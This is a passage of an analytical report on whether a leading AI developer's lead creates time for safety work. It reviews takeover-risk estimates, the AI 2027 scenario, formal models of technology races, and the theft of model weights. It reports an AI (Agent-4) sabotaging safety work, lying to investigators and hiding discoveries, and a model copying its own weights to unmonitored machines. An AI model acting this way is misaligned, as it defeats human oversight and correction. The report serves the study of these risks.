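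Checking the safety research may be the hardest part to shorten. Before the handoff, the company doesn't fully trust its AI systems, so people have to understand the research well enough to know it is correct. The AI2040 roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the main limit at about this point. Smarter AI systems wouldn't then produce more usable safety research, because the company would have to hold them back until people caught up. It could skip some of the checking, but then it would be relying on the systems whose reliability it was trying to establish.

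### Greenblatt's plans and estimates

In October 2025 Greenblatt sorted possible responses to misaligned AI into plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs the most, because it relies on a strong international agreement that removes most of the pressure to race. In Plans B and C, described earlier, the US government secures one to three years for safety work or a willing company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is for a company whose leaders won't slow down much, so a safety team has to do what it can while the company keeps training stronger models.

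The plans distinguish between the size of a developer's lead and its willingness to use that lead for safety. A company in Plan D might be just as far ahead as one in Plan C and still use its lead for very little safety work.

In a reply to an essay by Amodei, Greenblatt guessed that the chance of a misaligned AI takeover would be perhaps 20 per cent if Anthropic led by three months and used its lead to be more careful. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, though he didn't expect anyone to have such a lead. His overall estimate was about 40 per cent.

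These are one researcher's judgements. Nobody has measured how takeover risk changes with a lead, and nobody could until AI systems capable of a takeover exist. The difference between 40 and 20 per cent reflects both the three-month lead and the assumption that a fairly careful company is in front. According to the AI2040 summary, takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months, which is much more pessimistic than the 20 per cent estimate. By all these judgements, a few months' lead helps but leaves a very large risk.

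### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them the leading developer uses its lead for safety work. The developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. Staff find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to slow down.

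AI Futures Project splits the story at this vote. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the story continues as follows:

1. **October 2027.** OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English that people can read. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, while Safer-1 manages only 20.
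2. **November.** DeepCent is catching up. The President shuts down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain in the United States and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10 per cent.
3. **December.** OpenBrain has lost its lead, and the two companies have AI systems of about equal ability.
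4. **January 2028.** Hundreds of researchers, using Safer-1 to do most of the work, produce an aligned successor, Safer-2. The same work would have taken hundreds of top human researchers many years.
5. **February.** OpenBrain is slightly ahead again, thanks to its compute. Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times, and DeepCent's model 150 times.

Safer-1 illustrates Bostrom's point about performance. Its readable reasoning makes it much easier to supervise but slows its research, so it takes three and a half weeks to make the progress Agent-4 makes in one. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick alignment method that fails.

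The two-month lead runs out before OpenBrain has an aligned model. It gives OpenBrain enough time to investigate and switch to Safer-1, but the remaining safety work depends on the government pooling compute. Without the pooling, OpenBrain would have entered January level with DeepCent and with only twice DeepCent's compute. The story therefore supports the case for a short lead combined with a large reserve of compute better than the case for a short lead alone.

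The outcome also depends on how quickly OpenBrain solves alignment, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that its technical assumptions are optimistic. It presents the slowdown ending as a forecast of how people might muddle through, not as a recommended plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), argues that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but it isn't evidence that the events are likely.

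### Objections and replies

**The leader may not know how much slack it has.** Suppose Alder thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it has four months of slack and a 25 per cent chance that it has only one. A three-month pause is shorter than its average slack of 3.25 months, but would still carry a 25 per cent chance of coming second. If Alder badly wants to avoid losing, it will plan for one month of slack even though it probably has four.

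One reply is that Alder can use its slack gradually, pausing for a few weeks at a time and resuming if Birch speeds up. This works only if Alder has recent information about Birch. Developers could also publish more about their training, though formal models of races suggest that more information can sometimes make rivals take greater risks.

**The leader may use its lead for something other than safety work.** Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its regained lead to race against China. When it regains the lead in February 2028, the President chooses a strategy that the story calls "We win, they lose", and the United States and China both start building robot factories and weapons. Two months later OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Some people beg for more time before it designs even more capable successors, but DeepCent is too close behind.

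The AI2040 roadmap is similarly doubtful about real companies. It expects a much less reasonable course than its own plan, with companies improving their models too quickly and never deliberately deciding when to hand over control. It suggests using AI systems to demonstrate the dangers more clearly, which could make companies and governments more willing to spend time on safety. A law could also require companies to spend that time. Both proposals imply that a lead doesn't make companies willing to use it for safety.

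**The leader may use up its lead too early.** If Alder pauses for three months while its models are still weak, it uses up most of its slack on research that later models could do in days. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers a fictional developer, Magma, which is within a few months of the frontier and expects AI systems to automate AI research within three years. The paper advises Magma to keep scaling up and preparing until AI systems meaningfully speed up research, and only then to give up lead time by slowing down.

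This is good advice for a company that will really stop later, but it is also convenient for one that never intends to, because a developer can always argue that the next model will be better at safety research than the present one. Waiting is also dangerous if the company loses control of its models before it reaches the planned stopping point. The AI2040 roadmap accepts some of this danger to save time for a later pause, but it recommends pausing earlier if the company has a large lead. Some work has to start early in any case, because people need time to learn how to check AI research and a company can't set up good security during a three-month pause.

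**The extra months may not solve the problem.** If alignment needs a scientific breakthrough that is decades away, a few months won't be enough unless AI systems can do most of the missing research. Doing 25 years of work in three months would require research to go 100 times faster. The AI systems would also have to report their results honestly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI system called Agent-4 hides its most important discoveries because they would help people expose it.

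A leader can use some of its time to gain more. The AI2040 roadmap includes having AI systems develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that governments can slow down together. A company could also stop improving its models, let a rival overtake it and give the new leader its safety research. That would free all its resources for safety and show governments that it was serious. AI2040 describes chief executives as unlikely to agree to this, and the new leader might not use the research.

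Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since recommended a much longer delay than any company's lead could provide. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a delay 30 times as long as the slack Alder had. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. The plan doesn't depend on one side being far ahead. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability rather than allow one project to build an overwhelming lead. It does need an agreement that both governments can verify, which is much harder to arrange than a pause by a single company.

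## What do formal models of technology races predict?

In most formal models of a technology race, the leader takes more care as its lead grows. In several, the follower takes less care as it falls further behind, so a larger lead can lower or raise the total danger. These models are games with exact rules, played by companies or countries with fixed goals. They can show whether an argument about leads is consistent, but not whether real developers have those goals.

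Researchers solve most of the models by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that later papers on AI races still start from. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

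A team gets 1 point for winning safely and 0 for a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two developers from the earlier example, both know that Alder's capability exceeds Birch's by D. How much safety can Alder maintain without losing the race?

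1. If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D to Birch.
2. If Birch lets Alder win, Alder succeeds with probability s and Birch gets 1 − e. On average this is worth s(1 − e) to Birch.
3. Birch therefore undercuts Alder whenever s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.
4. Alder wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is more than 1.

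Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at this level, winning would not compensate the second team for the extra risk.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, Alder can double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

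This is also the best case. When e is below 1, less careful outcomes are stable too. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, Alder could get stuck at a safety level of 0.4 if Birch had already cut its own to about 0.1, because Alder would lose the race if it became any more careful.

The model expresses a lead as a multiple of the speed a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Applying it to a six-month lead therefore requires an estimate of how many months dropping them would save. If it saved a developer 12 months, a six-month lead would be D = 0.5, and the chance of disaster at e = 1 would be 50 per cent. If it saved only three months, the same lead would be more than enough for complete safety.

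The model also assumes that the leader, Alder, can use its lead only to be careful, so it leaves open whether a real company would use its lead for safety.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and how much the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

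| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they make it closer. The average distance between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so when µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Extra teams don't increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

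The effect of information is more surprising. A team that has no idea where it stands gives up some safety for only a small improvement in its chance of winning, so it stays fairly careful. Once everyone knows the scores, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A leader with a large lead may be more careful for knowing about it, but on average the close races do more harm. (If enmity and µ are both low, though, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.)

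In this model, the leader's knowledge that it is ahead, the second link in the chain, helps only when the lead is large.

### When the follower gambles

In the basic model, the follower chooses its safety level only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race over many periods. Two states gain technical knowledge at uncertain speeds, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait or build the technology now. If it builds, it chooses between a more capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states, and a weaker version that it understands better.

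The effect of a lead depends on the follower. If the follower is only moderately hostile to the leader, or so far behind that it would probably lose even by cutting corners, it doesn't gamble, and the danger is lower than in a close race. If it is more hostile and not far behind, it gambles on a risky version of the technology because that is its only good chance of winning. The danger then falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner near the end of a race who is tempted to take a short cut because they are close enough to win by cheating but too far back to win honestly.

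A follower like this can make the leader reckless too. The leader may build early to stop the follower from building something worse.

Their other counter-intuitive finding is that safety research can increase the danger. Suppose a state could build a powerful system with a 10 per cent risk of disaster or a weaker one with a 2 per cent risk, and it chooses the weaker one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system to 5 per cent. If the state now builds the powerful system, the risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states were already willing to build the powerful system.

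Safety research done during a pause doesn't always make the next system safer, because the leader may use what it learns to justify building something more dangerous.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a lead more directly. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1, and both sides lose K in a catastrophe. The frontrunner is more likely to win, but neither side is certain to.

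Whether a state pauses depends on K and on q, the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice. Under the paper's formulas, with a winner-takes-all prize and fairly low uncertainty, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if K is at least 5.2q − 1, and will pause while its rival races if K is at least 19.7q − 1. A bigger lead lowers q for the frontrunner and raises it for the follower, so the frontrunner becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

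The table shows this calculation for three sizes of lead. In the last column, K = 2, so a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | K at which the frontrunner pauses with a pausing rival | K at which the frontrunner pauses while its rival races | K at which the follower pauses with a pausing frontrunner | Stable outcome at K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
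| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | Both pause, or both race |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | Both race |
| 88% | Any | 1.4 | 3.6 | Frontrunner pauses, follower races |

When the two states are evenly matched, they can agree to pause, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. If one has a modest lead, they cannot reach such an agreement because the follower would rather race. If the lead is large, the frontrunner pauses while the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent (0.38 × 0.15), compared with 15 per cent if both race and zero if both pause.

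At K = 2, a larger lead is good if the two states would have raced anyway, and bad if they would have trusted each other enough to pause. Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue for a moratorium, and they think the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, which makes a joint pause more likely. They acknowledge that a one-off choice between pausing completely and racing is a simplification. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

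### When a shared disaster doesn't deter

Many people would expect a large enough danger to stop a race by itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it has no such effect. Two equal players decide when to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I and works safely with probability p. If it fails, both players lose K. In a winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are:

- player who deploys first: pV − (1 − p)K − I
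- player who comes second: −(1 − p)K

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Coming first is better whenever pV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let V = 10, K = 20, I = 1 and p = 0.5. Deploying first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, and coming second is worth −10. Each player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, since coming second is worse. With K, I and p fixed, a player will deploy once V reaches 2, but expects a net loss from deploying until V reaches 22. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region". Doubling K to 40 moves the top of the range to 42 and leaves the bottom at 2, so a worse disaster only makes the region larger.

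The result depends on assuming that when a player waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at that moment, so waiting does not make a disaster less likely. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, both would have more time for safety research, p would rise, and K would matter again. The paper contrasts its result with a RAND model in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and the prospect of a severe enough disaster leads them to hold back.

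The players in the model are equal, so the equations contain no lead, but the paper discusses one in words. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was years from being able to deploy, the leader could ignore the competition and wait until deployment was worth the risk. Competition would matter again as the rival got closer to that point. A follower that saw the leader about to deploy might also rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

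The paper also finds that players who worry most about safety may race hardest. If Alder thinks its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and Birch's only 40 per cent, Alder has an extra reason to come first, worth 0.1 × K. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the disaster. The paper names Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as examples of people who reason this way. For a leader like this, a larger lead makes slowing down safer and the distrusted rival less likely to win.

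### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms that watch each other and adjust, each choosing any speed from zero to full at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises steadily at less than full speed. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows with the distance above the threshold and continues during a pause.

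The analysis mainly covers equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible, so two firms that would prefer to pace may race because each expects the other to. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium.

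The risk above which both firms do better by pacing depends on how much profit they would give up. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced, and by 10 per cent if they paced by keeping level with the threshold. If both start at the threshold, they do better by pacing when racing carries a risk equivalent to more than about 10 per cent a year.

In the pacing equilibrium, a lead matters because a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a month and the threshold rises by half a unit. If the leader, Alder, pauses two units above the threshold, safety takes four months to catch up. Alder can wait that long if its rival, Birch, is at least four units behind. If Birch is only one unit behind,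 it draws level after a month, with both firms still 1.5 units above the threshold.

So a larger lead allows a longer pause, but not necessarily a safer one, because Alder also chooses how far to run above the threshold before it stops.

Hidden leads are worse than visible ones because when firms can keep new capabilities secret for a time, each can build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes racing in secret more tempting. The internal leads described earlier in this report are hidden in this way.

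In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in its future profits is greater than the risk of disaster. For example, it continues if another month of progress would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster.

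Fudenberg and Koh assume that progress is worth at least as much to a firm when its rival is more advanced. A leader whose rival has stopped far behind therefore stops no later than one with a close rival, and often earlier. But no leader stops before a monopolist would. If a month's progress would still be worth 3 per cent to a firm with no rival, a lead of any size won't make the firm stop to avoid a 2 per cent risk. A lead can therefore make a firm only as cautious as a monopolist, which may not be very cautious, because a monopolist counts only its own lost profits and ignores everyone else's losses.

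Information also plays a different role in the two models by Fudenberg and Koh than in the earlier *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses its safety level once and knowing about a close rival can only tempt it to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can respond to each other, so information lets one firm stop knowing that the other will see it and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

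Faster information isn't always better. If each firm suspects that the other might be a reckless type that never stops, quick detection means a firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. When trust is moderate, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though even faster detection restores it.

### The reward for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of a race comes from competition for a commercial prize. In its model, three equal companies each choose how much compute to put into capability research as AI begins to automate that research. A catastrophe would hurt all three, but each company considers only the share of the danger it adds that falls on itself. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to reach superhuman AI, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose a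 single binding rule to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent.

These numbers describe a scenario. The paper takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points.

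The paper leaves out visible leads, but its payoff formula implies something about them. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Because the prize is never certain, even a leader gains from going faster:

| Head start over two level rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Fall in the competitive reward for gaining one more month |
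|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | – |
| 6 months | 44% | 4% |
| 12 months | 55% | 16% |
| 24 months | 75% | 48% |

On these assumptions, a six-month lead barely reduces the pressure to race. But this result depends heavily on the assumption about how decisive early arrival is. If the first company to arrive took everything, a company with a short but secure lead would gain almost nothing by speeding up.

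The number of companies also changes the result. Two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four would take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. The paper reports a similar finding from a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts those companies towards speed. Both results fit the earlier point that a national lead does less for safety when several close competitors share it, although neither concerns the size of a lead.

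If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals would slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

The paper contradicts Bostrom, who expected openness to make the race more dangerous. In this model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. The companies would slow down as much as under the common rule. Bostrom assumes that developers would still differ in compute and data, so they would still have a reason to race. His assumption is more realistic, and the paper notes that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

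Like Stafford and colleagues, the paper finds that companies offset some of the benefit of safety work by going faster. When a rule raises the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies also move more compute from serving customers to capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, but it would fall to about 4 per cent if the companies also agreed on their speed.

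### People and language models in a simulated race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants raced in pairs, each choosing in every round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

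The player in front won 100 points but risked losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The loser kept its smaller payments from each round without facing this risk.

The finding that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment didn't assign leads at random. The researchers' planned comparison, between the two higher levels of risk, found no clear difference. Participants' choices also depended heavily on the opponent's last move. That makes the effect of position harder to isolate, because an opponent who has just chosen Unsafe has often just moved ahead.

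In the experiment, only a winner can suffer a setback, so a reckless follower endangers nobody else. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people who are behind would act if the risks they took could cause a disaster for everyone.

The results also contradicted an evolutionary model of the same game. In such models, players copy successful strategies, so strategies that earn more spread through the population. This one had four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent after starting safe or unsafe. It predicted that players would choose Unsafe 98 per cent of the time with the 60 per cent maximum and 2 per cent of the time with the 90 per cent maximum, but people's choices did not change so sharply between the two.

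In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini models.

Being behind had no consistent effect on the language models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which resembles the human pattern. When the prompt set the company executive's risk-taking at one of the two highest levels, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those in last place.

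Language models also may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven newer models may do better, but their choices are weak evidence of how a company or a government would respond to a lead.

### The assumption behind the disagreement

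The models agree more about leaders than about followers.

| Model | Important assumption | What a larger lead does to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The follower must take more risk than the leader to overtake, and the extra risk grows with the lead | The leader becomes safer, up to complete safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | The follower can build a risky version early | Safety improves if the follower is weak or only moderately hostile, and worsens if it is capable and very hostile |
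| Roussel and colleagues | Racing always gives the follower some chance of winning, at a fixed risk | The leader is more willing to pause and the follower less willing |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Waiting does nothing to reduce the danger from the rival | The leader can wait while it knows the rival is far behind (discussed in words only) |
| Fudenberg and Koh, adjustable speeds | Firms see and respond to each other's progress | The leader can pause for longer, though a hidden lead makes pacing harder |
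| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | A firm stops only when the risk outweighs its profits | The leader may stop earlier, but never before a monopolist would |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Arriving early improves the odds of a prize without settling them | The reward for more speed falls slowly (implied by its formula) |

The disagreement comes mostly from differences in how much a follower can gain by cutting corners on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower that is 0.5 behind a perfectly safe leader must accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster to overtake, so it would rather lose unless it is very hostile. In the moratorium model, a follower far behind can triple its chance of winning by accepting a 15 per cent risk, so it races.

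Which case is closer to reality depends on how many months a developer would save by dropping its precautions, which none of these papers measures. If dropping them saves a few weeks, a Chinese developer six months behind couldn't win that way, and an American leader could keep its own precautions without being overtaken. If it saves most of a year, the Chinese developer might well take the risk, and the American lead would give it a reason to do so.

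## What changes if weights that speed up AI research can be stolen?

A rival can also wipe out a lead by stealing the leader's model weights. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief gets a faster way to build the next model as well as the product that most technology thefts provide. A leader that fears this has less time to spend on safety. In the example worked through below, the leader loses 18 months of slack to the theft, but it would lose all its slack only if the thief were much faster than its supply of chips suggests.

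### Why this theft is different

A spy who steals model weights needs only chips to run the model, whereas building a fighter jet from stolen plans still takes factories and years of work. If the model can do AI research, the spy can set many copies of it to work on a better model, which can then help build an even better one.

Google DeepMind's safety policy covers this danger. According to the policy, as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), misuse of models that speed up AI progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

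Aschenbrenner set out the theft argument at length in 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He worries most about China stealing an automated AI researcher just before AI starts improving itself very quickly. China could then automate its own research at once, even if it had been far behind. It might skip safety precautions, because a few months' lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. The United States would have to hurry too. Even if it still came first, Aschenbrenner thinks its lead might be one to two months instead of one to two years, with "no room at all to get safety right".

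He didn't think the theft of GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would have helped China much. Models have since become more useful for research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

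### Who would want the weights?

Thieves could have several reasons to steal weights, most of which have little to do with the US lead. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that anyone would steal them to sell the model to the public. A country such as Russia has too few chips to undercut OpenAI's prices, and OpenAI could respond by releasing a better model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee isn't sure the weights would be worth that much.

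A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or to develop weapons. Activists who believe in open software might publish it. A government probably wouldn't, because publication would expose the theft. A developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, and later use the passphrase to prove that the model is its own. Banerjee also includes the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy its weights to computers that nobody is monitoring.

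The motive for stealing weights that matters most to the US lead is early access to an unreleased model that speeds up research. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research fivefold and might take the lead. He thinks a model that didn't speed up research would be less worth stealing. Thieves may also get only one chance, since the developer would probably tighten its security afterwards, so they have a reason to wait for a model that can do research.

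### A worked example

A discussion on the web forum LessWrong puts numbers on the argument. It began with a post by a user called tlevin, who thinks that policy on catastrophic AI risk may come down to two requirements for models that could dramatically speed up research. The developer should be open about the model's existence and safety, and nobody should be able to steal it. (tlevin works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and posts in a personal capacity.)

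In the example, X and Y are rival companies or countries. X has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model and another four to train a superintelligence, or eight months in total. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so each step would take it 20 months. If Y steals X's current model, it needs 40 months to reach superintelligence. If it can't, it first has to spend about 18 months building a similar model, so it needs about 58 months.

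X's slack is therefore 32 months after a theft (40 − 8) and 50 months without one (58 − 8). The theft shortens X's slack by a year and a half, but X still has far more than any real developer is likely to have.

tlevin is mainly worried about a pessimistic case. X can't be sure how long Y will take, and tlevin puts the low end of X's estimate at five months after a theft. Y could then finish before X even if X did no safety work at all. Without a theft, Y would first need at least 12 months to match X's current model, so it couldn't finish in under 17. X would have nine months of slack and could divert 9/17 of its compute, or about 53 per cent, to safety. It would also have 17 months rather than five to negotiate with Y.

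| Case | Y's time after theft | X's slack after theft | Y's time without theft | X's slack without theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tlevin's pessimistic case | 5 months | none (3 months short) | 17 months | 9 months |
| Central case | 40 months | 32 months | 58 months | 50 months |

X might plan for the pessimistic case even if it thought the central case was much more likely. tlevin assumes that leaders on both sides would consider losing the race only somewhat better than extinction.

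Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to X and a disaster 0. Working more slowly cuts the chance that X's own AI causes a disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, but makes X more likely to come second. These probabilities are invented.

| X's choice | Chance that X comes second | Value to X if coming second is worth 0.1 | Value to X if coming second is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed after a theft | 5% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
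| Slower after a theft | 25% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Full speed, no theft | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slower, no theft | 2% | 0.88 | 0.89 |

If X hates losing, it slows down when its weights are safe and races when they aren't. If it minds losing less, it slows down in both cases, but only barely if the weights are stolen. Theft therefore changes X's behaviour most when the two sides are very hostile, which fits the role of enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

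### How well the example holds up

The ranges in tlevin's example are inconsistent. X thinks it would need 2 to 8 months for each step, while Y, which knows less, thinks X would need 1 to 16. Y has a fifth of the compute, so X should expect Y to need 10 to 40 months per step, and Y should expect to need 5 to 80. tlevin swaps these two ranges. Each range also covers only one step, but Y has to complete two.

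With those mistakes corrected, the low end of X's estimate for Y is about 20 months, if both steps are equally quick. X would then have 12 months of slack even after a theft, and 24 without one. Y's own estimate would start at ten months, still longer than the eight X needs.

The reason for X's uncertainty matters more than the arithmetic. If X is unsure only about how hard the research is, then easier research would speed up both X and Y. If each step takes X one month instead of four, Y needs five months per step, so X finishes both steps after two months and Y after ten. Y starts with the same model but has a fifth of the compute, so it always comes second if X keeps going at full speed.

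Y can finish in five months while X needs eight only if something helps Y alone or slows X alone. Y might have chips that X doesn't know about, or better methods, or X might lose several months to a failed training run. These are reasonable worries, but the example doesn't show that they are likely.

A formula separates the effect of theft from the effect of compute. Let G be the months Y needs to match X's current model without stealing it, T the months X needs to reach superintelligence from there, and k the number of times longer Y would take from the same starting point. Then:

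- slack after theft = (k − 1)T
- slack without theft = G + (k − 1)T

Theft costs X exactly G months, whatever the compute ratio. In the central case G is 18, T is 8 and k is 5.

The loss matters more when AI research is fast. If X needed one month instead of eight to reach superintelligence, a theft would cut its slack from 22 months to four. If X needed two months and Y only twice as long, a theft would cut X's slack from 20 months to two, close to the drop that Aschenbrenner describes. His argument is much stronger if AI improves itself within weeks than if the process takes years.

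Beliefs about theft matter as well as theft itself. If Y steals the weights and X doesn't notice, X might plan around 50 months of slack, spend 36 of them on safety and finish four months after Y. If Y steals nothing but X suspects a theft, X may race just as hard as if one had happened, so good security helps X to be cautious only if X trusts it.

Finally, tlevin assumes that neither side can verify a promise such as spending half its compute on safety. If they could, X might slow down without relying on its lead. A deal between the United States and China that requires no trust is a fundamental part of the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Kokotajlo and his colleagues' plan for delaying superintelligence. The supplement also considers who should see algorithmic secrets and have real-time access to data centres. Such access can conflict with security, since an inspector who learns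 enough to check a promise may also learn how to build the model.

### When the government secures the laboratory too late

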